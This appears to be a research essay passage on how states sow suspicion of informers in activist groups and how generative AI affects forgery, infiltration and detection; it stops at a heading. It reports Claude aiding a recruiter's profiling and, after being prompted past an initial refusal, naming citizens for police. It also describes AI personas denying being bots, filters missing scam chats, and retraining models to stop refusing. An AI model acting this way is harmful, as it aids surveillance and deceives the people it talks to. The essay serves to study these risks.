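In June and July 2026, Spamouflage accounts circulated flyers altered to show wrong details for a Safeguard Defenders event and for Tibetan and Uyghur protests. Fulde-Hardy had not seen the network do this before (*Save the Date for Spamouflage*, 2026). The aim was probably to keep people away, as when the Stasi sent a telegram cancelling a cabaret performance in Dresden. Graphika found that the network had also posed as Safeguard Defenders in January 2025, in posts calling for the overthrow of the Spanish government. If an organisation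 has to keep denying fake announcements, its supporters may stop believing the real ones. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another network, probably Chinese, that targeted Chinese people overseas and opposed new American data centres.

### Suspicion among the exiles

Few accounts describe exiles coming to suspect each other, and in the most detailed one the state may have played no part. Gao Zhi, a Chinese factory worker turned dissident living in the Netherlands, knew Wang Jingyu, a far more prominent exile. Wang told reporters that Communist Party agents had phoned in bomb threats to the Chinese embassy in Bangkok and to hotels, leaving the names of Gao's family so that the Thai police would arrest them. The only supporting documents were two emails that appeared to come from the Dutch immigration service. Wang vouched for them, but Dutch officials told the American broadcaster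 NPR (2024) that they were forgeries.

The two men fell out. Gao gave NPR more than 700 other forged emails, supposedly from Dutch and Thai officials, that he had believed were genuine.

Su Yutong had written 19 stories that featured or mentioned Wang Jingyu for Radio Free Asia, a news service funded by the US government. She told NPR that he had tricked her as well, sending her screenshots in 2023 that indicated Gao was on his way to Germany to kill a fellow dissident. Anybody who believed the screenshots would presumably have taken Gao for an agent of Beijing, so the trick, as she described it, was close to snitch-jacketing. But no public evidence shows that the Chinese state was involved in the screenshots, or that anyone made them with AI.

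Su had also received bomb threats, which she at first blamed on the Chinese government. After reading NPR's investigation, she was no longer sure. Exiles who have suffered years of real harassment have good reason to suspect Beijing in the next incident, so they can easily mistake a private deception for a state operation.

Some of the exiles were real informers. In August 2024 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Shujun Wang, a scholar who had helped found a pro-democracy foundation in New York, of acting as an illegal agent of China. He had passed information about other activists to the Ministry of State Security while presenting himself as one of them. Another New York man was convicted in May 2026, but prosecutors accused him of running a "secret police station" for China in Manhattan, not of informing from inside a dissident group, according to IANS's *Chinese diaspora, activists in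 US face growing transnational repression* (2026).

Exiles also know that the police can pressure a comrade through relatives in China. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues, 2026), a submission to Canada's refugee board by researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes threats against family members as a specific feature of Beijing's monitoring of people overseas. Someone threatened this way might inform unwillingly, and would have good reason to hide the threats from friends.

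Recruiters of informers have already used AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese operator who used Claude, the company's AI model, to seek informers on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It then drafted approaches in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not speak, and translated the replies as they arrived. Some of the people contacted received offers of payment. Claude refused requests to interrogate people covertly and to create fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, and did not report whether anyone had accepted an offer.

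Other Chinese security users had Claude monitor Teacher Li's account and profile activists abroad. One bureau wanted the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Much of this information would have been public, but exiles who discovered how much the police knew could easily conclude that somebody had informed on them, just as Newton suspected an informer when the FBI had been tapping his telephone. In a separate case, Claude refused to write a "stability maintenance" report, the official term for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting produced guidance naming ten private citizens in China for the police to control.

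Nobody in these cases used synthetic evidence to brand a dissident an informer. The closest example OpenAI's investigators found was an X account that in January 2025 replied nine times to a tweet by Teacher Li quoting Safeguard Defenders. The replies called them foreign spies, and one cartoon put the word "Spy" on the back of the group's research director. Accusing a dissident of working for the West may lead Beijing's supporters to despise them, but it differs from accusing them of working for Beijing, which would lead other dissidents to shun them.

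The lack of any known case of this kind is only modest evidence that none has happened. OpenAI could check the user's claims because the operators had posted hashtags, obituaries and cloned profiles publicly. A forged chat sent privately to five members of an exile group would leave nothing to search for unless one of them published it. If the forger used a model running on a police computer, no AI company would see it either.

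## What generative AI changes in cost, scale and detectability

No state is known to have used synthetic evidence to falsely label a loyal activist an informer. The best evidence of what AI would change therefore comes from related activities, mainly police personas, romance scams and Russian forgeries, and from experiments on whether people can tell what is real.

### The price of a police persona

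Massive Blue, a New York company, sells American police a product called Overwatch, which runs fake personas on social media and in text messages. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* (April 2025), based on public records requests, described personas meant to collect intelligence on "college protesters", "radicalized" activists and suspected traffickers. The personas included a "college protestor", an "external recruiter for protests" and, according to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*, which quotes Wired, a 25-year-old from Dearborn, Michigan, with Yemeni parents and the Arabic dialect of Sanaa. GCHQ's staff, by comparison, had complained in 2011 that they had too few advisers in Arabic.

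Pinal County in Arizona signed a $360,000 contract, which the state's Department of Public Safety funded from a grant for preventing human trafficking. The package included round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media, and "up to 50 AI personas". If all 50 were active, each cost

$360,000 ÷ 50 = $7,200

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of a patrol officer at about $76,000 in 2024, so the same money would have paid almost five officers for a year. GCHQ's employees could each keep two or three convincing personas going. If the contract covered one year, the comparison looks like this:

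| Who runs the personas | Personas for $360,000 | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Overwatch, with all 50 active | 50 | $7,200 |
| Overwatch, with only 10 active | 10 | $36,000 |
| Officers running three each | about 14 | about $25,000 |
| Officers running two each | about 9 | $38,000 |

At full use, an AI persona costs between a fifth and a third as much as one run by an officer. Overwatch stops being cheaper if the county uses fewer than about 10 to 15 personas. The software saves more when officers' costs beyond their salaries are included, although somebody still has to be paid to read what the personas collect. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* puts the county's spending at "nearly half a million dollars", which would raise the lowest price per persona to almost $10,000.

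It is much less clear what the county got for its money. 404 Media reported that Overwatch had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024. According to Criminal Legal News, the sheriff's office said it had made none after six months but was following a lead in an arson case. When a county supervisor asked how the program worked, the chief deputy said the details were "essentially trade secrets". Arrests are an imperfect measure, because a persona that only gathers intelligence on protesters may never lead to one. But nobody outside the company and the police can check whether the personas fooled anybody.

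AI personas were still being offered to police after the publicity. In August 2026, *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026), from the Arkansas public radio station KASU, described a company offering them to departments across the United States. In October, Cole's *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (2026) reported the arrest of a man who had tried to meet an AI persona he believed was a 15-year-old boy. This child-protection case shows that such personas can deceive a suspect, but not that police use them on political groups. Pinal County may have trouble paying for Overwatch. The Arizona Department of Public Safety (2026) announced that its anti-trafficking programme had received no new money for the 2027 fiscal year, and the original grant probably came from that programme.

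Overwatch is built to collect information rather than to accuse anyone. A persona that a group has accepted could also spread a rumour, and a "recruiter for protests" persona could act as an agent provocateur by urging people to break the law, though there is no evidence that any persona has done either. The news coverage could do some damage by itself, because any student who has read about the "college protester" persona has a new reason to doubt a stranger who joins the chat, even though fifty personas cannot join every student group in America. The FBI similarly wanted activists to imagine an agent behind every mailbox.

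### Which work AI speeds up

The forging itself was a small part of earlier campaigns. Hoover's laboratory needed about 24 hours for two handwritten pages, while the Stasi's department for churches and opposition had roughly 15 employees for every case. Most of the labour went into learning about people, talking to them and managing informers. How much a campaign gains from AI depends on how much of this labour the AI can do. If it does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the same staff can run

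1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

times as many campaigns.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides a measured value for *p* from romance scams. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficked workers in Southeast Asian compounds. Scammers befriend strangers by text message for weeks, then senior staff persuade the victims to "invest". In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust, mostly from scripts. If AI did that work ten times faster, the division could run about 4.6 times as many scams. Even if AI did it instantly, the other 13% of the work would limit the gain to about 7.7 times.

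For a campaign like the Stasi's, *p* is probably lower. Officers had to recruit informers, arrange call-ups and find out what a particular parish would believe. If AI could do half of that work, which is a hypothetical but plausible figure, the gain would be at most a factor of two.

AI may save police the most time on profiling, because it can read more than any office could. The Chinese operator who had Claude search more than 100 WhatsApp groups for lonely or indebted people was doing work that the FBI did with wiretaps and field agents. Translation has become routine. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the chat so far. Their managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear that the Chinese government was watching.

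The insiders also said not everything was automated because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models. Governments pay wages, so they have more to gain from automation.

Imitating a particular writer has become cheap too, if the forger has enough of that person's writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 159 readers, including 28 trained writers, compared human and AI passages written in the style of well-known authors. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers found the human imitations much more faithful to the author's style. After the researchers trained a model further on one author's complete works (fine-tuning), the same trained writers preferred the AI's imitations. The median cost was $81 per author.

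An activist's everyday writing seems harder to copy from a handful of samples than a novelist's prose. In *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues had models imitate more than 400 everyday writers. The models came fairly close in news articles and emails but struggled with the looser style of blogs and forums, which is closer to how activists write to one another. However, police who have seized someone's phone may have years of messages to train a model on, and newer models are probably better at imitation.

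### What remains scarce

Even a perfect imitation of someone's style is of limited use to a forger who lacks inside information. The report that ruined Albertson described a recent party meeting. The letter to Newton's brother convinced its reader because the FBI was tapping telephones, and the rumour about Reiprich worked because the Stasi had his friends in its cells. AI can't reveal what people said in a closed room, but it can help the police make much more use of a single leak. If an informer exports a group's chat history, the police get every nickname, grudge and unexplained absence in it, and a model can search these for coincidences that would make a loyal member look guilty.

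The forger also needs someone the group believes. In San Diego an informer made the damaging remark at a meeting, and in Jena interrogators did. Similarly, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told NPR in 2024 that propaganda operators who cannot put their material in front of people "in a way that seems credible" will struggle. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reported that the impact of Russian posts written with ChatGPT's help depended more on the reach of the accounts than on the AI text.

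Cheap forgery may stop working if the state overuses it. A group of 50 that receives convincing evidence against 30 of its members will probably conclude that the evidence is fabricated. AI is more useful to the state for accusing one member and answering every follow-up question than for accusing everyone at once.

### Seven days on WhatsApp

The state could also try to use AI to create a person the group would trust. Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could win someone's trust better than a human could. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community, of whom 22 remained after a pilot and some withdrawals. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days they texted two strangers on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was an AI, but the researchers didn't tell them until the end.

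The human partners had six hours of training, and both they and the AI followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks. The AI mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Other software made it seem human by breaking long replies into short messages, adding typing errors, waiting before answering and going offline at night. The software also summarised each day's conversation so that the AI could refer back to it.

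The volunteers reported significantly more trust in the AI on questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both partners equally). They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One said the AI "made me feel heard and understood".

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human 18%, or about ten and four of the 22 volunteers. This result is weaker than it looks, because the same people faced both requests and the correct test depends on how many agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would occur about 18% of the time. The apps also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game.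 The evidence that people trusted the AI more is stronger than the evidence that they obeyed it more.

Some volunteers became suspicious, but most were easily reassured. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, an apology for being forgetful was enough. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified the right one. The clues had already been in the messages, but people read them differently once they knew there was something to find. Activists who are falsely told that there is an informer among them will reread old messages in the same way, and may find clues that mean nothing.

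The study is small, and its volunteers had agreed to talk to strangers and risked nothing. Members of a threatened group would be warier, and many would want to meet in person. The human partners were also beginners, not professional infiltrators. However, the AI was an early 2025 model, and much more capable ones were available by late 2026.

Asking a suspicious contact whether it is an AI does not help much. Researchers put five such questions, including "Are you a bot?", to three companies' models playing the human role, and asked each model every question 20 times. The models stayed in that role all 300 times.

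### Fake leaks in Latin America

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Russian operators had used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record). The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also targeted domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Some of the forgeries circulated online, and at least some of the false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials.

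An official denial does little to counter a fake leak, since a government would also deny a genuine one. But these forgeries were public, so journalists could examine them, which they could not do with a file sent privately to a few exiles.

Most of the operation did not depend on AI. The operators ran a front called the Social Research Center and recruited people in Latin America, who did research for it and produced much of what it published. OpenAI thought these employees did not know who they were working for. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), AI-made fakes were a minority of the workload, and the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In those reports they claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist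 whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to news of it by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The deception needed a plausible letter, knowledge of a Polish grievance, and teachers who trusted the authority.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers an Iranian campaign, in which AI apparently mattered more. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and their pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such authentic-sounding English. A persona that can fool an editor by email could probably also join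 a group that communicates only online.

### Recognising a single fake

People are bad at telling synthetic media from real media. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. People did best on audio (62%) and worst on text (52%). If they make both kinds of mistake equally often, someone with 55.5% accuracy who says "this is fake" provides a likelihood ratio of only

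0.555 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 1.25

so the listener's opinion should hardly change anyone's mind.

Tests on newer material gave similar results. *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people who took a Microsoft quiz, and found that 62% were right. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners recognised a clone as AI-made about 60% of the time, and that about 80% of the time they thought a clone and the real recording came from the same person. The listeners were comparing strangers' voices, so old friends of the speaker might do better, though they are also the people most likely to be upset by what they hear.

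Software can do much better under good conditions. Microsoft's own detector was right more than 95% of the time on the quiz images. But detectors often learn the quirks of particular image or voice generators and fail on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) collected fakes that circulated in 2024, comprising 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. It scored detectors by the chance that they rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best freely available detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than in older tests. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

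A forger can also test fakes against the detector before sending one. If a program catches 95% of fakes, a forger with a copy of it can generate new versions until one passes, which takes 20 attempts on average and perhaps a few minutes. When the group runs the same program on that version, it passes again. A clean result is then worthless as evidence that the material is real, however accurate the detector was in tests.

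Imitated writing is also hard for software to detect. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, detectors flagged 97% of the passages AI wrote from instructions alone, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Detectors rely on patterns typical of standard chatbots, and fine-tuning removes many of them.

Large detection tests mostly use faces, voices and pictures, so there are few good error rates for the items most useful for accusing someone of informing, such as chat screenshots and internal police memos. These items have few features to examine, since a screenshot shows only standard letters on a plain background. A forger could always make one without AI by renaming a contact on a spare phone and typing both sides of the conversation. AI mainly improves the words. It can write six months of messages in two consistent styles, with references to real events, where a human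 forger would have lost interest or made a mistake.

### Records of where a file came from

Since inspecting a file is unreliable, some companies have tried to attach proof of its origin, known as its *provenance*. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021. It works roughly as follows:

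1. A camera or program calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, the device or software, and any edits.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key, for which the manufacturer or another recognised organisation vouches.
4. A person who receives the file can recalculate the hash and check the signature.

If both match, the file has not changed since the named device or program signed it. The record does not prove that the scene was genuine. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a forged letter, and it would have signed the pictures Chinese officers took of hostile posters they had put up themselves.

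A missing record is very weak evidence that a file is fake, because most genuine files don't have one. Many cameras and phones don't create these records, and many websites and messaging apps strip them from shared files. If 99% of fakes and 97% of genuine pictures arrive without a record, the likelihood ratio for a missing record is 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02. Activists also have good reasons to delete these records, which could identify whoever took the picture.

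Some developers add similar records, or invisible watermarks, to what their AI models produce. Finding one is good evidence that a picture is synthetic, but its absence is weak evidence that the picture is real, since a forger can remove it or use a model that never adds one.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a finding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that people distrust authentic material more when its record is incomplete or falsified than when it has none. A state might therefore only need to damage that record to make a group reject a genuine recording.

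### What the developers can see

Companies have exposed most of the known campaigns by watching how people used their services, rather than by recognising fakes. A hosted model such as ChatGPT runs on the developer's computers, so every request arrives with an account, a time and a network address. Investigators can look for accounts that work together, read what the users asked for, and search the internet for the output. OpenAI traced the Chinese police operations this way. The Russian operators had ChatGPT write their internal reports, a shortcut that Linvill told NPR "helped get them caught".

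An open-weight model can run on the user's own computer, so the developer has no prompts to investigate and no account to ban. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. When a developer's model refuses a request, careful operators may therefore switch to other tools, as apparently happened with the campaign against Takaichi.

Operators who stay with hosted models can split the work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for what appeared to be another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the video, and the other company would presumably have seen a request for a video with no sign of its purpose.

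Even a developer that can see every conversation may not recognise an infiltrator's. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-scam chats and ran them through three filters that companies use to screen messages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of comparable tax-scam chats, which contained threats and urgent demands, but only 2% of the romance chats. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance chats. Both filters flagged them for reasons unrelated to the scam; in one case, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly tease about awkwardness as harassment. The filters were unlikely to detect the scam because, in its early stages, the scammer is simply kind to the victim. An AI persona befriending members of a protest group would look just as harmless.

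### The liar's dividend

Better forgeries also help guilty people, because others can dismiss real evidence against them as fake. The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) called this advantage the *liar's dividend*.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested in *The Liar's Dividend* whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals and then saw how the politician involved supposedly responded. When participants read about the scandal, politicians who called the story misinformation gained support, and did better than those who stayed silent or apologised. When participants saw video of the scandal, the same claim had little or no effect.

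The data date from 2020 to 2022, when convincing AI video was rare, so video may now give less protection. The participants were judging politicians they had never met. Someone who hears a friend of ten years call a recording fake has much stronger reasons to believe the friend. The result for text is the most relevant to activists, since most accusations of informing have come as letters, reports or, more recently, messages.

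The size of the dividend depends on how easily the state can forge that kind of evidence. Consider again a group of 50 with two informers, so that each member starts with a 4% chance of being one. Suppose that a recording of a member talking to a police handler eventually surfaces for 20% of informers. When such recordings were hard to fake, perhaps 0.2% of loyal members would have faced one. The chance that a recorded member was an informer was then

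(0.04 × 0.20) ÷ (0.04 × 0.20 + 0.96 × 0.002) ≈ 81%

If cheap voice cloning lets the state fake incriminating recordings of 5% of loyal members, the same calculation gives about a 14% chance that a recorded member is really an informer. A real informer caught on a genuine tape could then truthfully say that most such tapes are forgeries.

Loyal members benefit from the same doubt. Albertson would probably have had a better chance in a party that knew how well the FBI could copy handwriting. But the group loses a way of telling loyal members from informers. It may expel loyal people if it believes recordings, and keep informers if it ignores recordings. The state can put the group in this position by forging only a few recordings, or even just by letting people know that it can.

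### How much this changes

The case that AI changes little rests on earlier operations that worked without it. The FBI got Albertson expelled by forging a handwritten document. In San Diego it needed only two coincidences and a remark, and better forgery would not have made that easier. The hard part was always finding out what a group already feared and having someone credible say it. OpenAI concluded that the Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

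People who expect large changes can accept all of this and still argue that states could target more groups. A state with 150 officers for this work could run ten cases at the Stasi's ratio of 15 employees per case. If AI only doubled their output, they could run 20, and if they gained as much as a scam compound might, about 77. Police could then target a tenants' group or a dozen exiles in a foreign city, who would once have been too unimportant to pursue and who have little experience of being targeted. Governments without an agency like the Stasi could also try these methods.

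The disagreement is mostly about whether the state finds it harder to get labour or access to the group, and that varies between groups. The state would still need an infiltrator, a compromised phone or a plausible coincidence before any forgery could hurt a group of friends who have met weekly for years, so AI probably changes less for them. In a chat group of strangers that anyone can join, members know each other only by what they type, and a persona can stay for months at almost no cost. The change is already large for such a group, because the AI that won people's trust over seven days in 2025 needed only their phone numbers.

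The known cases probably make AI seem less useful than it is. They involve operators who were careless enough to type their plans and reports into an American company's chatbot, where the developer caught them, so they are weak evidence of what more careful operators can do.

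## How activists have checked accusations and identities

In October 2010 British environmental activists confronted a man they had known for years as Mark Stone. He confessed that he was Mark Kennedy and had been an undercover police officer. His friends had an advantage over the comrades of William Albertson or Siegfried Reiprich, because public records can disprove an infiltrator's invented name. An informer uses a real name and has a real past, so a records search would find nothing wrong.

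### Mark Kennedy's passport

According to the Camden Civil Rights Project, Kennedy infiltrated a group of campaigners in Nottingham in 2003, posing as a long-haired professional climber who always seemed to have money. He then began a six-year relationship with an activist known as Lisa. In Police Spies Out of Lives' *Mark Stone undercover*, Lisa recalls that he came to her father's funeral and discussed with her where she should live and work. She had assumed police might attend a meeting or demonstration, but she never suspected her partner.

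Kennedy says the police gave him a passport and a driving licence in the name of Stone, according to Powerbase's *Mark Kennedy*. If so, inspecting them could not have exposed him, because the state had issued them. In 2009 his handlers moved him to a desk job. He left the police, joined a private security firm and went back to his activist friends without the false passport, New Statesman reported. In 2010 Lisa found a passport in his real name.

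Kennedy explained away the passport in another name, and Lisa spent months in doubt. Friends then searched public registers and found his son's birth certificate, which gave the father's occupation as police officer. This was much stronger evidence than the passport, since people may have a second name for many reasons.

The activists announced his confession online on 21 October. Two days later they showed their evidence to some groups at the Anarchist Bookfair but did not publish it, according to Peace News' *Spy outed*. The press took little interest until January 2011, as *Everyone was questioning everything* (2024) notes. That month the trial of six activists accused of planning to occupy a power station collapsed, and judges later quashed the convictions of 20 others.

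Peace News reported that Kennedy also confirmed that a woman called "Lynn Watson" was an infiltrator. He was telling the truth, but his word alone should not have settled it, because a confessed spy who wanted to do more damage could have named a loyal member.

### A birth certificate and a death certificate

Another group had used public records to catch an undercover officer 34 years earlier. Richard Clark belonged to the Special Demonstration Squad (SDS), a London police unit that infiltrated political groups from 1968 to 2008. Under the name "Rick Gibson", he joined the Troops Out Movement, which wanted British soldiers to leave Northern Ireland, and rose to its national leadership. In September 1976 he applied to join Big Flame, a small socialist organisation.

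Some members of Big Flame were already uneasy. Gibson had no political past and no Irish connections, and had embarrassed everyone when it was his turn to lead a discussion. They told him that they ran a routine check on every applicant, and asked about his family and schooling. Powerbase's *Rick Gibson (alias)* describes what they found:

| What they checked | What they found | His explanation |
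|---|---|---|
| His school | No record of him | He had been expelled and was ashamed to admit it |
| A relative in north-east England | She had never heard of him | The relative must have moved |
| The national register of births | A Richard Gibson, born in the right year | None needed |
| Local registers | The same birth, and the child's death soon afterwards | A mistake at the records office |

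His explanations for the school and the relative were believable, and the national birth register seemed to clear him. But SDS officers took the identities of children who had died, so their cover names had genuine birth records. The London police used about 80 such identities and issued passports in the children's names, according to an investigation reproduced by the civil liberties group Statewatch.

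Finding a birth record therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, since it would turn up for a loyal member and for an SDS officer alike. Suppose that a death record matching the name, date and place of birth turns up for every officer using this method, but for only one loyal member in 10,000 through some clerical muddle. In a group of 50 with two such officers, a match would raise the chance that a member was one of them from 4% to

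(0.04 × 1) ÷ (0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.8%

Members of Big Flame took Gibson to a pub and waited until he went to buy a round of drinks. When he came back, both certificates were on the table. He turned white, according to Richard Chessum, a friend of his in the Troops Out Movement, who heard the story from one of those involved. Police records confirm that activists confronted Clark with the death certificate.

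The certificate proved that Clark was not Rick Gibson, but not that he was a policeman. He claimed to be a criminal on the run, which would also have explained the false name. Big Flame suspected that he worked for the police, military intelligence or a fascist group. The members wanted him out in any case, so they did not have to decide which explanation was right.

The activists who uncovered Clark told only people who needed to know, partly to avoid spreading paranoia. They also gave one or two people an account of the investigation in sealed envelopes, to open if anything happened to the investigators. Because they kept the case quiet, activists elsewhere did not learn how the police built false identities. But Clark's colleagues in the SDS used the case as a cautionary tale for decades, according to Scobie, Marquis and Heron (2023), lawyers for Chessum and others, in *Closing submission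 for Tranche 1 of the Undercover Policing Inquiry*.

In the 1990s Helen Steel, an environmental campaigner, had to work out the same method alone. Her partner, the SDS officer John Dines, had told her he was John Barker and then disappeared. She found a birth certificate that matched everything he had told her, according to a Guardian article preserved by News Sniffer. She learned that the real John Barker had died as a child only when she later looked for a death record.

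Registers do not help activists check people born abroad, and they can mislead about adopted people, trans people and anyone else who has changed their name. AI makes it easy to forge a picture of a certificate. Activists can avoid that problem by ordering a copy from the register office, but they are still trusting records that the state controls.

A photograph of a passport is weaker evidence of identity. In a recent case outside policing, a woman grew suspicious of a man who called himself Christopher Morton, and he sent her a picture of a passport in that name. The Spectator reported that she accepted it, but he was a journalist working undercover for the campaign group Hope Not Hate.

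### The Undercover Research Group's standard of proof

The Undercover Research Group, which British activists set up in 2013, studied exposed undercover officers and listed what they had in common. The group's list, *The Fifteen Questions We Work With* (2020), covers whether anyone has met the person's family, whether the home looks lived in, whether work takes them away for weeks, and whether they own a vehicle and readily offer lifts. It also covers ready cash, close friendships with key organisers, odd treatment by the courts, and a sudden departure.

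Many loyal activists would match several of these descriptions, and the group warns that a high score only justifies further investigation. The answers also overlap. Suppose each of five traits, such as owning a van or having spare cash, is twice as common among infiltrators as among loyal members. If the traits were independent, all five would have a likelihood ratio of 32 and would raise a 4% chance that someone is an infiltrator to about 57%. But if all five come from having a well-paid job with a company van, they count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, which raises the chance only to about 8%.

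The Undercover Research Group therefore treats the questions as a way to decide whom to investigate. Its *Was My Friend a Spycop?* states that suspicion alone "never" justifies spreading rumours or naming someone publicly, and that the accuser must first investigate and produce solid evidence. Almost every successful investigation the group knew of began when several people who had known the officer compared what they remembered. The group wants those people to stay in control of the inquiry while it advises them and does the specialist research.

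This standard protects loyal people, but someone who has noticed something odd may need months and several helpers to prove it, and some investigations never reach an answer. The booklet also covers how people can support one another when that happens.

The questions are also dated, because they are based on officers who worked before 2011, when a newcomer without an online past was unremarkable. The group noted in 2020 that social media had made it harder to appear without a past, and that the police were looking at building "online legends" in response. Generative AI could now supply years of posts, photographs and invented friends, so an online history is weaker evidence of a real identity than it was.

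### Known mistakes

Most recorded mistakes are failures to recognise an officer. When Chessum and his girlfriend first met Gibson, they seriously discussed whether he was a state agent, but a year or two later they laughed at themselves for being so paranoid. Two students who had each had a sexual relationship with Gibson did better with less evidence. They noticed that he always left before morning and never came at weekends, and concluded that he was a policeman with a family.

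Activists have also misidentified a disguised officer. In 2002 the BBC interviewed a former infiltrator under the name "Brian", with his face barely visible. Chessum and two others who had known Gibson were sure that Brian was Gibson, partly because he spoke warmly of friendships he had betrayed. In 2018 the public inquiry revealed that Brian was a different officer. Gibson had been a policeman too, but Brian's warmth was weak evidence that they were the same man, because many officers made friends in the groups they infiltrated.

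It is harder to say how often activists have accused loyal people. The police keep their agents' identities secret, so they do not clear innocent people, and groups rarely publicise charges they have dropped. In Germany some people could eventually consult their Stasi files, but Britain has never opened its police files in that way.

### What the public inquiry has confirmed

The Undercover Policing Inquiry, which the government set up in 2015, confirmed in August 2017 that Gibson had been an SDS officer, 41 years after Big Flame proved that his identity was false. The inquiry's chairman, Sir John Mitting, had thought the deployment "unremarkable" until people who had known Gibson gave evidence, and he thanked Chessum for correcting him.

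The released files also show that on 2 September 1976, shortly before the confrontation, Clark hosted or attended a meeting whose "major aim" was to defeat the leadership of the Troops Out Movement, and that he was one of five people proposed to replace it. Big Flame could not have known this. Scobie and colleagues call it an attempted coup and argue that Clark's managers approved, because they signed his reports. Geoffrey Craft, the manager who signed many of them, told the inquiry that he had not known how senior Clark had become. That is hard to believe given how many reports he signed, but the signatures do not prove that anyone ordered Clark to divide the movement.

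Former partners and activists had also exposed other officers who have since testified, including Mark Jenner, Jim Boyling and Carlo Soracchi, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Sarah Hemingway instructed in Tranche 3 of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* and the chambers' account of the 2026 hearings. The police had known more than they admitted. The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* (2026) reported that an internal police report from about 2014 or 2015 listed 24 alleged sexual relationships involving 19 officers. The internal report acknowledged that some of the people concerned did not know they had been involved with an officer, and the police chose not to tell them.

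The inquiry has not yet examined Kennedy's unit, the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, but courts have examined some of its conduct. According to Police Spies Out of Lives, a tribunal found a "formidable list" of human rights breaches in September 2021, in a case that Kate Wilson, another activist Kennedy deceived, brought against the police.

The inquiry may not reach the unit. It finished hearing open evidence about the SDS in September 2026, but *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026) records that the Home Office had begun consulting in July on the "structure, scope and format" of the rest of the inquiry. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026) reports that people who had been spied on boycotted the consultation questionnaire as "rigged" and published their own report.

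### Requiring proof, and limiting access

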